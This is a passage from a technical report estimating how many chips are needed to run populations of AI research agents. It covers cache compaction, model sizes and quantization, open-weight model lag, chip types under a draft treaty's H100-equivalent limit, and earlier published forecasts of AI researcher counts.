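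Deleting individual entries from the cache, without writing a summary, carries different risks. Most such methods keep the entries the model has used recently. *AgentKV* (2026) points out that an agent's work goes through phases, and a later phase may need entries that the current one does not use. Deletion can also interfere with reuse. *IntentKV* (2026) explains that if the server moves the remaining entries to close the gaps, it may not recognise them as the same prefix on the next turn, and would then have to run a new prefill.

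Whether early compaction is worthwhile depends on the model. With Kimi K2.6, a project short of memory could use it to run twice as many agents, though each would take somewhat longer per task. With V4.1-Flash, a 142,000-token context takes up only 0.13 GB, so compacting early would lose the same information but free almost no memory.

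## Smaller and cheaper models

The memory left for contexts depends on how much space the model's weights take up, and the chip time per token depends on how many of those weights the model uses to process it. The size of the weights and the number used per token both vary widely among the models in use at the end of 2026, and developers keep finding ways to reduce them.

### What is known about model sizes

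Companies that release their models' weights also disclose the models' sizes. DeepSeek lists V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active, and the smaller V4-Flash at 284 billion, with 13 billion active. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, of which 104 billion are active, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Before Moonshot released the weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that 50 billion were active. That would be correct if the model consisted entirely of experts, because each token uses 16 of the 896 experts, but every token also passes through the attention layers and other shared parts.

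Estimates for closed models are much rougher. Bojie Li of Pine AI tests how many facts a model can recall and infers its total size by comparing the result with those of 89 open models. Thompson, who keeps a public table of model sizes, reports Li's estimates as 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Across that range, holding the model at 4 bits per weight would take 9 to 78 GB200 chips. A critique, *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, disputes the quality of Li's questions and how Li scores the answers.

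Training compute is another clue, though outsiders have tended to overestimate it. Anthropic's chief science officer made this point about Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some took far fewer, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

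A standard approximation connects training compute to model size:

Training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations come from the forward pass and four from the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov used Anthropic's disclosure to revise an earlier guess about the Opus 4 models. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or about 3 × 10^26 operations. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10^25 operations.

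The disclosure doesn't settle the question, because a smaller model trained on more text can use the same compute. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 80 trillion tokens would also take just under 10^26 operations. If Nesov's new guess is right, the weights of an Opus 4 model require 14 times as much arithmetic per token as those of Kimi K2.6 and about 4 times as much as those of Kimi K3. Estimates of chips per agent based on open models could therefore be far too low for Claude.

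### Mixture-of-experts and the smallest workable cluster

All the open models above use mixture-of-experts layers, each with hundreds of experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

Each layer of DeepSeek V4 Pro has 384 experts to choose from, plus one shared expert that every token uses. The router stores a learned vector for each expert. It multiplies this by the vector that represents the token, which gives a single number, *z*. Lockwood, in *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, names the function that turns *z* into a score:

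Score = √(ln(1 + e^*z*))

The router picks the six experts with the best scores. The layer then adds their outputs to that of the shared expert, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The next layer has its own router and experts, so a token can take a different path through every layer. The first three layers assign experts by a fixed rule instead of by score.

A router could send most tokens to the same few experts, which would overload the chips that hold them and leave others idle. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that the model keeps a balancing method from DeepSeek V3, which nudges the selection towards underused experts.

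Routing greatly reduces the arithmetic. One token takes about 98 billion operations in V4 Pro's weights, compared with 3.2 trillion in a dense model of the same total size. Routing doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the chips must keep all the experts in memory. A layer's choice of experts depends on the previous layer's output, so the server cannot determine far in advance which ones a token will need. With a hundred agents writing at once, nearly every expert is in use anyway.

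The size of the weights therefore sets a minimum number of chips. The table uses 186 GB of memory for a GB200 chip and 80 GB for an H100. The weight sizes for the DeepSeek models are estimates that assume the same average number of bits per weight as in Kimi K3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Size of weights | GB200 chips to hold the weights | H100s to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
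| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 160 GB | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB | 3 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 890 GB | 5 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB | 9 | 20 |

The practical minimum is higher, because the agents' contexts also need memory and models are easiest to split across 4, 8 or 16 chips. V4 Pro would normally take 8 GB200 chips and Kimi K3 16. Sixteen H100s, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, could hold V4 Pro but not Kimi K3.

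A project could get around the minimum by keeping some of the weights in the server's ordinary memory, but the agents would become very slow. Eight H100s hold at most 640 GB of Kimi K3's weights. The other 920 GB would have to cross the links from ordinary memory on every pass, which would take 1.8 seconds at about 64 GB a second for each chip. Even with speculative decoding at three tokens per pass, each agent would write fewer than two tokens a second, but the average agent needs 22.

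The minimum number of chips needed to hold a model hardly matters for a large fleet of agents. In vLLM's tests, a chip served about 14 working agents with V4 Pro and 2 with Kimi K3. At those rates, the 8 chips needed to hold V4 Pro would serve about 110 agents, and the 16 needed to hold Kimi K3 would serve about 32. Only a project with fewer agents than that needs more chips to hold the model than to serve its agents.

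The minimum may rise with future models. Vladimir_Nesov argues in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that most of the cost of serving a model comes from its active parameters and its cache, so developers have little reason to keep total parameters far below what their hardware can hold. Cost does limit the number of active parameters. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* describes how developers responded to the surge in demand after ChatGPT by training smaller models on more text, which makes training more expensive but each later use cheaper. If both pressures continue, open models will need larger groups of chips to hold them, but not necessarily more chip time per token.

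### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Developers have usually trained models with 16 bits per weight. A common 8-bit format has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction, which gives about 250 possible values. The usual 4-bit format has only 15 possible values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

Fifteen values would be too few if they were the same for the whole model, so MXFP4, the format Kimi K3 uses, gives each block of 32 weights its own scale, which is a power of two. If a block contains the weights 0.24, −0.11 and 0.02 and its scale is 1/16, dividing by the scale gives 3.84, −1.76 and 0.32. These round to the nearest available values, 4, −2 and 0.5, and multiplying by the scale gives 0.25, −0.125 and about 0.03. If the same block also contained a weight of 3, the scale would have to rise to 1/2, and −0.11 and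 0.02 would both round to zero. Blocks are kept small so that an unusually large weight reduces the precision of at most 31 others.

MXFP4 stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scale shared by 32 weights, so it uses 4 + 8 ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per weight. Kimi K3's published files take up 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or 4.46 bits per weight, so nearly all of the model must be in the 4-bit format. DeepSeek also stores V4 Pro's experts in 4 bits, and uses 8 bits for most of the rest.

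At 16 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would occupy 5.6 TB and need 31 GB200 chips. At 8 bits it would need 16, and in its published form it needs 9. The time to read the weights falls in the same proportion, which speeds up decode. Arithmetic speeds up less, because a chip generally multiplies two numbers at the speed of the wider format. According to i-SCOOP's *Kimi K3*, the model combines its 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer.

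Rounding a finished model's weights can make it less accurate. Moonshot reduced this problem by rounding the weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so that training could compensate for the errors. Kimi K3 and V4 Pro therefore come in 4-bit form, and their test results in that form already reflect any loss of accuracy. A project that uses them can't count on quantization to halve the hardware again. Going below 4 bits would leave even fewer possible values for each weight.

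The loss of ability from rounding is poorly documented for tasks that last for hours, and short tests could easily miss it. Suppose rounding raises the chance of a fatal mistake at each step from 0.1% to 0.2%. The success rate on a 20-step task falls only from 98% to 96%, but on a 1,000-step task, about eight hours of agent work, it falls from 37% to 14%. Real agents can notice and correct many of their mistakes, which would make the difference smaller. The example is therefore more a reason to test quantized models on long tasks than an estimate of the loss.

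### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In its simplest form, the teacher writes answers to many prompts and the student learns to predict that text. This needs only the teacher's output, so it works even when the teacher is a closed model that a company sells access to.

Its weakness is that the student learns from situations the teacher gets into. When the student works alone and makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, its training offers little help in recovering. On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write the text while the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. A common training objective is to minimise, at each token:

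Σ *p*(student) × ln(*p*(student) ÷ *p*(teacher))

The sum runs over every token that could come next. It is zero when the two models' probabilities match, and large when the student gives a high probability to a token that has a very low probability under the teacher. This method normally requires the teacher's weights, or at least detailed access to its probabilities. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek used it for V4 Pro, first training separate specialist models for different fields and then distilling them into one.

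Small models seem to match large models more closely in reasoning than in knowledge. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash reasons about as well as V4 Pro when it can think for longer, but does slightly worse on factual knowledge and the most complex agent work. The extra thinking offsets some of the reduction in computation from using a smaller model. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and V4 Pro has 49 billion, so V4-Flash needs less computation only if it uses fewer than about 3.8 times as many tokens.

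The gap can be much wider on research tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran leading models on Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of 70 scientific research tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Anthropic's large Claude Opus 5.5 completed 59% of them and its smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 20%. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better than Haiku. It completed 58%, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and cost about a fifth as much per task as Astra across Artificial Analysis's wider set of tests. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed the sizes of these models or how much each one relied on distillation, so the scores don't show how small a model can be and still do research.

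### How fast a fixed ability becomes cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The decline was fastest when an ability was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

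Other methods give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and a 3.2-fold fall on another. It also cites earlier work in which Epoch AI estimated that token prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold.

In one recent case, the cost fell faster than Roodman and Bye's average. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on 3 September. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Over those eleven weeks, a 13-fold annual decline would have reduced the cost only to about 59%, and even a 75-fold annual decline only to about 41%.

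The difference in list prices could explain nearly all of this saving. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, $10 per million fresh input tokens and $1 per million reused input tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $10, $2 and about $0.10, given the 95% discount on reused input in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). An agent at the working rate would cost $34 an hour with GPT-6 Astra and $4.80 with GPT-6.2 Sol, or 14% as much. OpenAI sets these prices, and they may not reflect how much chip time each model uses.

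The same problem affects the 13-fold figure. Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips, which don't reduce the number of chips of a given type that a project needs. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI fell six times as fast as the price of compute. If they compared the rates on a logarithmic scale, as their other comparisons suggest, the price of compute fell about 1.5-fold a year. That leaves a fall of about 8.5-fold a year from everything else, including smaller models, better serving software and lower profit margins. Nils Lehr, a commenter on the article, points out that investors also subsidise AI companies' prices. The number of chips needed for a fixed ability therefore probably falls by less than 8.5-fold a year, though still by a large factor.

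The amount of thinking a model does also changes the cost of a given score. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on its index at the highest effort setting and 35 at the lowest, which cost a tenth as much. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36 at its highest setting. An operator whose work needs a score of about 35 could use either Opus at low effort or Haiku at high effort, and it isn't obvious from the models' sizes which would need fewer chips.

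### How far open-weight models trail

A project that can't buy or steal access to a closed model has to use one whose weights are public. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is longer for some kinds of work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, on cybersecurity tasks. On narrow tasks it performed about as well as a closed model from February, a lag of four months. On longer exercises, in which an agent must work through a simulated network, it matched only a model from November 2025, a lag of seven months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed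 American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3.

At the current pace, agents can improve substantially in seven months. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help doubled between March and October.

Models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card lag further behind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts their lag at a year or less on several benchmarks. A consumer card has far less memory than any model in the table above needs, so with a lag that short, matching last year's abilities would take very little hardware. Whether this holds for research depends on how well those benchmarks predict research performance.

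### Benchmark parity and long research work

Artificial Analysis provided a partial test when it revised its index in October 2026. It added multi-step research and coding tasks for agents, and raised the share of the index with private questions or answers to 60%. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. Models with released weights were 26 points behind.

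Some of the earlier near-parity probably came from training on public test questions or similar tasks, and some from tests that had become too easy to separate the leaders. The new index can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way, the old scores overstated the open models' abilities. But one open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored highest of all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another test of command-line work.

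The gap was among the widest on Terminal-Bench-Science, the part of the index closest to research. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 34%. The best open-weight model, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, completed 13%, and most other open-weight models completed fewer than 10%.

The scoring magnifies small differences between models because a model gets credit for a task only if its work passes every check. If each task had ten independent checks, pass rates of 95%, 90% and 82% per check would be enough to produce scores of about 60%, 35% and 14%. A human researcher might still use work that fails one check in ten, but an unattended agent that builds its next experiment on that work may waste days because of the error.

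A small model can be a good use of chips even if it often fails. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, V4.1-Flash would need 7.7 attempts per completed task on average, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 2.9. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes. If Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion, as Kimi K3 does, and the two models' attempts are the same length, V4.1-Flash would take about 40% as much arithmetic per completed task.

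That advantage disappears if the failures aren't independent. V4.1-Flash completed about 9 of the 70 tasks, and if those are the only ones it can do, running it again on the other 61 achieves nothing. The project also needs a way to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the goal is a faster program but hard when the task is choosing which line of research to pursue. Small models are therefore most useful for work that software can check.

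Strong benchmark scores also overstate what the largest models can do. In November, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its capability index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six met the standard it expects of employees.

The exchange rate of about 10 agent-hours per human hour rests partly on METR's test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. If open models trail by four to seven months on research as well, the best of them had caught up with GPT-5.5 by December, and the same rate applies to them. Results on Terminal-Bench-Science suggest a longer lag. V4.1-Flash would need almost five times as many attempts as GPT-6 Astra for each completed task, raising the rate from 10 to nearly 50. For a project limited to released weights, 10 to 50 is a more cautious range,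 though it covers only tasks that an open model can complete.

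## Why the kind of chip matters as much as the number

The number of chips a project needs also depends on which chips it has. Most of the figures so far are for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, which a project under export controls may not be able to buy. Treaty drafts and industry statistics usually count chips in H100-equivalents.

### What an H100-equivalent counts

The conversion to H100-equivalents uses arithmetic speed alone:

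H100-equivalents = number of chips × (speed of the chip ÷ speed of an H100)

Epoch AI's database of chip sales measures computing power in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's speed at 8-bit precision. By its figures, an A100, the H100's predecessor, equals 0.32 of an H100, and Huawei's Ascend 910C equals 0.77. By this measure, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

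Agents also need memory to hold their contexts and memory bandwidth to generate tokens. The table lists Nvidia's and Huawei's published specifications, with the ratio to an H100 in brackets.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | HBM | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.0 × 10^15 (1) | 80 GB (1) | 3.35 TB/s (1) |
| H200 | 2.0 × 10^15 (1) | 141 GB (1.8) | 4.8 TB/s (1.4) |
| H20 | 0.3 × 10^15 (0.15) | 96 GB (1.2) | 4.0 TB/s (1.2) |
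| B200, in a GB200 rack | 5.0 × 10^15 (2.5) | 186 GB (2.3) | 8 TB/s (2.4) |
| B300, in a GB300 rack | 5.0 × 10^15 (2.5) | 288 GB (3.6) | 8 TB/s (2.4) |
| Rubin | 17.5 × 10^15 (8.8) | 288 GB (3.6) | 22 TB/s (6.6) |
| Ascend 950DT | 1.0 × 10^15 (0.5) | 144 GB (1.8) | 4.0 TB/s (1.2) |

Epoch AI's database lists the H100 and H200 together, at one H100-equivalent each, although the H200 has 76% more memory. The most extreme case is the H20, which has more memory and bandwidth than an H100 but counts as less than a sixth of one.

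The count also depends on the precision at which chip speed is measured. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses 16-bit operations. A Rubin is only about four times as fast as an H100 at that precision, because Nvidia put most of the improvement into 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would allow three Rubins if measured at 16 bits, but only one at 8 bits.

### Four fleets under the same limit

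The next table shows the largest fleet of each chip that would stay within the draft treaty's limit. The last column estimates how many contexts of 142,000 tokens would fit in HBM if the fleet ran DeepSeek V4 Pro. It assumes 40 KB per token, roughly what today's servers seem to use, and one copy of the weights for every 16 H20s.

| Fleet | Total HBM | Total bandwidth | Contexts in HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
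| 16 H100s | 1.3 TB | 54 TB/s | 70 |
| 107 H20s | 10.3 TB | 428 TB/s | 760 |
| 6 GB300s | 1.7 TB | 48 TB/s | 150 |
| 3 Rubins | 0.9 TB | 66 TB/s | None |

The three Rubins have slightly too little memory to hold the model's weights. The H20s can hold 11 times as many contexts as the H100s. They have more than three quarters as much memory as a full GB200 rack, which counts as about 180 H100-equivalents.

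Memory is useful only if the chips can also do the arithmetic for the agents' tokens. At 65% efficiency, 16 H100-equivalents could do the arithmetic for V4 Pro's weights for about 700 agents at the working rate of 1 million fresh input tokens and 80,000 output tokens an hour. The H20 fleet has enough memory for about that many agents, whereas the H100 fleet would run out of memory at a tenth of that number. With Kimi K2.6, whose attention takes far more arithmetic, the same calculation gives fewer than 200 agents on either fleet, so most of the H20s' extra memory would go unused.

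Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market because the United States tightened its export limits in 2023. Those limits relied mainly on "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses the same measure and counts a chip as relevant to AI only if it scores at least 4,000. The H20 scores about 2,400, so it doesn't qualify. By Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20s in 2024. They add up to only 144,000 H100-equivalents, but they have as much HBM as 1.15 million H100s.

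### Epoch AI's index of agentic capacity

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*), which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The index models how much of a fixed workload each chip can serve and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents.

A GB300 rates roughly 25 times as high as an H100 on the index for agentic workloads, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), though its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Part of the difference comes from the links between chips. A GB300 in a rack of 72 rates about 1.9 times as high as a B300 in a server of eight, though both contain the same silicon. The B300 in the smaller server still rates about 13 times as high as an H100 (25 divided by 1.9).

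Epoch AI then combined the index with its data on chip sales. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. The two rates differ because newer chips make up a growing share of the total. Suppose an owner of 1,000 H100s adds 100 GB300s. In H100-equivalents, the fleet grows by 25%, from 1,000 to 1,250. By the index, the 1,000 H100s are worth 40 GB300s, so the fleet grows 3.5-fold, from 40 to 140 GB300-equivalents.

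An average unit of 8-bit compute could support about 1.8 times (4.6 ÷ 2.6) as much agent work as a year earlier. A cap fixed in H100-equivalents would therefore allow about 1.8 times as much agent work each year for an owner whose chips kept pace with the market. With the newest hardware, six B300s in an ordinary server already fall within the 16-chip limit, though by the index they can do the agent work of about 80 H100s.

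The index models particular workloads, and other workloads would give different ratios. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents' tasks vary widely in how much arithmetic they need relative to memory size and bandwidth. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a British benchmark, rejects single rankings for a similar reason, stating that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same." A November test on AgentX fits that view. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Amazon's chip delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as the Nvidia system, but the Nvidia system began its responses sooner.

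### Older and newer chips on the same work

Tests on real hardware also find a much wider gap between generations than arithmetic speed suggests, though its size varies between tests. Quilici and colleagues compared several generations on AgentX. With a few sessions of V4 Pro at a time, the H200 was competitive with the B200 in performance per dollar, but with many sessions it ran short of HBM and fell behind. On the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the B300 delivered 12 times the H100's performance per dollar. Because a B300 costs more than an H100, the gap per chip must be even larger.

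NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack achieves up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt on AgentX with V4 Pro, and roughly 80 times with the larger Kimi K3. In Artificial Analysis's test of how many agents a system can sustain, each GB300 supported 57.5 agents and each H200 supported 1.4, a ratio of 41, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The GB300 count is four times the 14 agents per chip calculated earlier from vLLM's results, probably because agents in the test use fewer tokens an hour. The ratio between the chips is therefore more useful than either count.

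Large models widen the gap between chips because their weights take up the same amount of memory on either kind. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, and V4 Pro's weights occupy about 890 GB of it, which leaves 30 GB per chip for contexts. Eight GB300s have 2,304 GB, which leaves 177 GB per chip. The GB300 therefore has almost six times as much room for contexts as the H200, with only about twice the memory. With the smaller V4-Flash, whose weights occupy about 160 GB, it has 2.2 times as much room.

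The gap also depends on how fast the agents have to run. In Nvidia's measurements, a rack of Rubins achieves up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack on agentic work (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). A Rubin has 3.5 times the 8-bit speed of a GB300, 2.75 times the bandwidth and the same amount of memory. Those differences can't easily produce a 30-fold gain when agents run at ordinary speeds, so the figure probably comes from running them at a speed the GB300 can barely reach, where its total output falls sharply. A project that runs its agents slowly should expect a much smaller gain.

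Software accounts for some of the gap. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimisation system, Maxwell, raised V4.1-Flash's throughput on B200s to three times vLLM's peak on the same chips. That beat every comparable published result for the GB300. Older chips may have similar room for improvement, since engineers have less reason to tune software for them. Quilici and colleagues say that Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20, runs Kimi K3 poorly partly because Nvidia and vLLM's maintainers have not focused on optimising it. A project with capable coding agents could do some of that work itself.

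Saying that a population of agents needs 100 chips therefore means little without naming the chip. An inspector estimating the number of agents from hardware needs an inventory of each chip's model, its memory and the size of the group it is linked to. A total in H100-equivalents isn't enough, because the same total can describe a hundred H20s or half a dozen GB300s.

### A project limited to older or restricted chips

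A project that has to run a large model on Hopper chips would need roughly 10 to 40 times as many chips as it would with GB300s. The low end comes from Epoch AI's index for eight-chip servers and the high end from Artificial Analysis's test. The H20 could fall outside the range, since it has only 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed and less memory.

The project can reduce the penalty by choosing a smaller model. V4-Flash fits on three H100s or two H20s with some room for contexts. On a server of eight H100s, its weights take up a quarter of the memory, leaving the rest for agents. The drawbacks of small models still apply, so this works best for tasks that software can check.

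Dividing the work between kinds of chip also helps. An H20 can perform about 74 operations for each byte it reads from memory, compared with about 590 for an H100, which makes the H20 poor for prefill but good for decode. A project with both could prefill on the H100s and decode on the H20s, though it would need fast links to move each agent's cache between the two groups.

More storage can partly make up for limited HBM. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the companies WEKA and Nebius ran 512 sessions of V4 Pro on eight B300s for eight hours. When they added shared solid-state storage for the caches, each chip produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour, and the share of successful requests that began within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. Without the extra storage, 60% of the prefill was for text the system had already processed. Chips with less HBM run out of room sooner,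 so without extra storage they have to recompute even more. But they also depend more on transfers from slower memory, which caused long delays for the H200 on AgentX.

Huawei's newest chips are another option. The Ascend 950DT has about the memory of an H200, about the bandwidth of an H20, and an arithmetic speed between those of the H20 and the H100. seldon.report's *5 December 2026* (2026) states that DeepSeek and MiniMax have shown it to be viable for production inference at "37% of Blackwell's economics". Blackwell is the generation that includes the B200 and B300. If the figure means 37% of the output per dollar, the 950DT is a far better substitute than the H100, which produced only a twelfth of the B300's output per dollar on Qwen3.5.

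Export controls limit a country's total compute more than they limit a single project. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. But a population of agents that needed 10,000 H20s would use only about 1% of the H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024.

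## Published estimates of AI researcher populations and the chips they imply

Several people have estimated how many AI workers a given amount of hardware could run. Dividing the hardware by the workers turns each estimate into a number of chips per worker. The figures below are in H100-equivalents, which ignore memory but are the only unit that fits all the estimates. Nearly all of them depend on two quantities:

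H100-equivalents per worker = tokens per second for each worker ÷ tokens per second from each H100-equivalent

### Running copies on the chips that trained the model

The chips used to train a model can later run many copies of it. In May 2023 Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, guessed in 80,000 Hours' *How quickly AI could transform the world* that GPT-4's training chips could run "maybe a million" copies of it, though he had not yet worked out the numbers. That September he gave a figure of 300,000 copies, each producing 10 words a second, in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023).

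*Counting AGIs*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the calculation:

Computing speed in training = 3 × 10^25 operations ÷ 115 days = 3 × 10^18 operations a second

Operations per token = 2 × 500 billion parameters = 10^12

Tokens per second = 3 × 10^18 ÷ 10^12 = 3 million

Copies = 3 million ÷ 10 tokens a second = 300,000

The calculation uses 10 tokens a second, but Davidson spoke of 10 words, which would be about 13 tokens and would lower the result to 225,000. It doesn't give a number of chips. By the same arithmetic, an H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would produce 400 tokens a second, enough for 40 copies, or 0.025 of a chip each. Chips seldom reach that efficiency when generating text. *Counting AGIs* cites an estimate of 256 tokens a second for GPT-4 on an H100, which takes memory bandwidth into account and would support about 26 copies.

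Davidson expected the number of copies to grow with each generation of models. If each generation had ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the last, training would take 100 times as much computing, but generating each token would take only ten times as much. The training chips could then run ten times as many copies with each generation, or 3 million of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

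A copy counts as one researcher only if it works as well as one. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) warn that the first systems able to automate AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts. At 3,000 copies per expert and 0.025 chips per copy, matching one expert would take 75 chips.

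*Counting AGIs* also has an estimate for 2030, based on a projection that one company will have 102 million H100-equivalents. It assumes a model 100 times the size of GPT-4, so each chip produces 2.56 tokens a second. The fleet could match the output of 20 million people who produce 10 words a second (about 5 chips per worker) or 225 million people at typing speed (about 0.5 chips per worker).

### From token prices

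In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast 100 million automated AI researchers, using the hardware expected by 2027. A footnote in Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* derives the number from the price of GPT-4 Turbo, which was $0.03 per 1,000 tokens:

Tokens per dollar = 1,000 ÷ $0.03 = 33,000

Tokens per hour = 30 million chips × $1 per chip-hour × 33,000 = 1 trillion

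Workers = 1 trillion ÷ 6,000 tokens an hour = about 170 million

Aschenbrenner gives the number of A100-equivalents only as "10s of millions", but 30 million reproduces the total. The 6,000 tokens an hour represent a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute. Aschenbrenner rounds the number of workers up to 200 million, then sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million workers. Before the rounding, each A100 supports 5.5 workers. At 0.32 H100-equivalents per A100, each worker needs about 0.06 H100-equivalents.

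The method assumes that the price of a token equals the cost of renting the chip for the time it takes to produce that token. If OpenAI was making a profit on each token, the chips were producing more tokens per hour than Aschenbrenner assumed.

Aschenbrenner also describes a faster version, with 1 million copies at 100 times human speed. It relies on a theoretical rule that a server can replace *k*³ copies with one that is *k*² times as fast, which cuts total output by a factor of *k*. If *k* is about 5 and half the fleet runs agents, each fast copy would use 15 A100s, or about 5 H100-equivalents.

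### From the human brain

An older method divides the available computing power by an estimate of the brain's, without using tokens. The usual figure for the brain, 10^15 operations a second, comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. According to *Counting AGIs*, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that this speed would be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, though that software might be very hard to create.

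*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, another online post, notes that an H100 is about as fast as the estimate for a human brain, which suggests one chip per worker. But chips rarely reach their peak speed in use. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI performed about 10^25 operations a day in 2025. At 10^15 operations per second per brain, that equals about 116,000 brains running continuously, or about 4 H100-equivalents per brain. If a worker needs a brain for only eight hours a day, this drops to about 1.4 H100-equivalents per worker.

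The method's weakness is that its estimate doesn't depend on which model is run. A language model might need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same work, or might be unable to do it with any number of operations. The method can give a rough forecast for software that doesn't exist yet, but a project that already has a model would do better to measure how many chips that model needs.

### From what customers use

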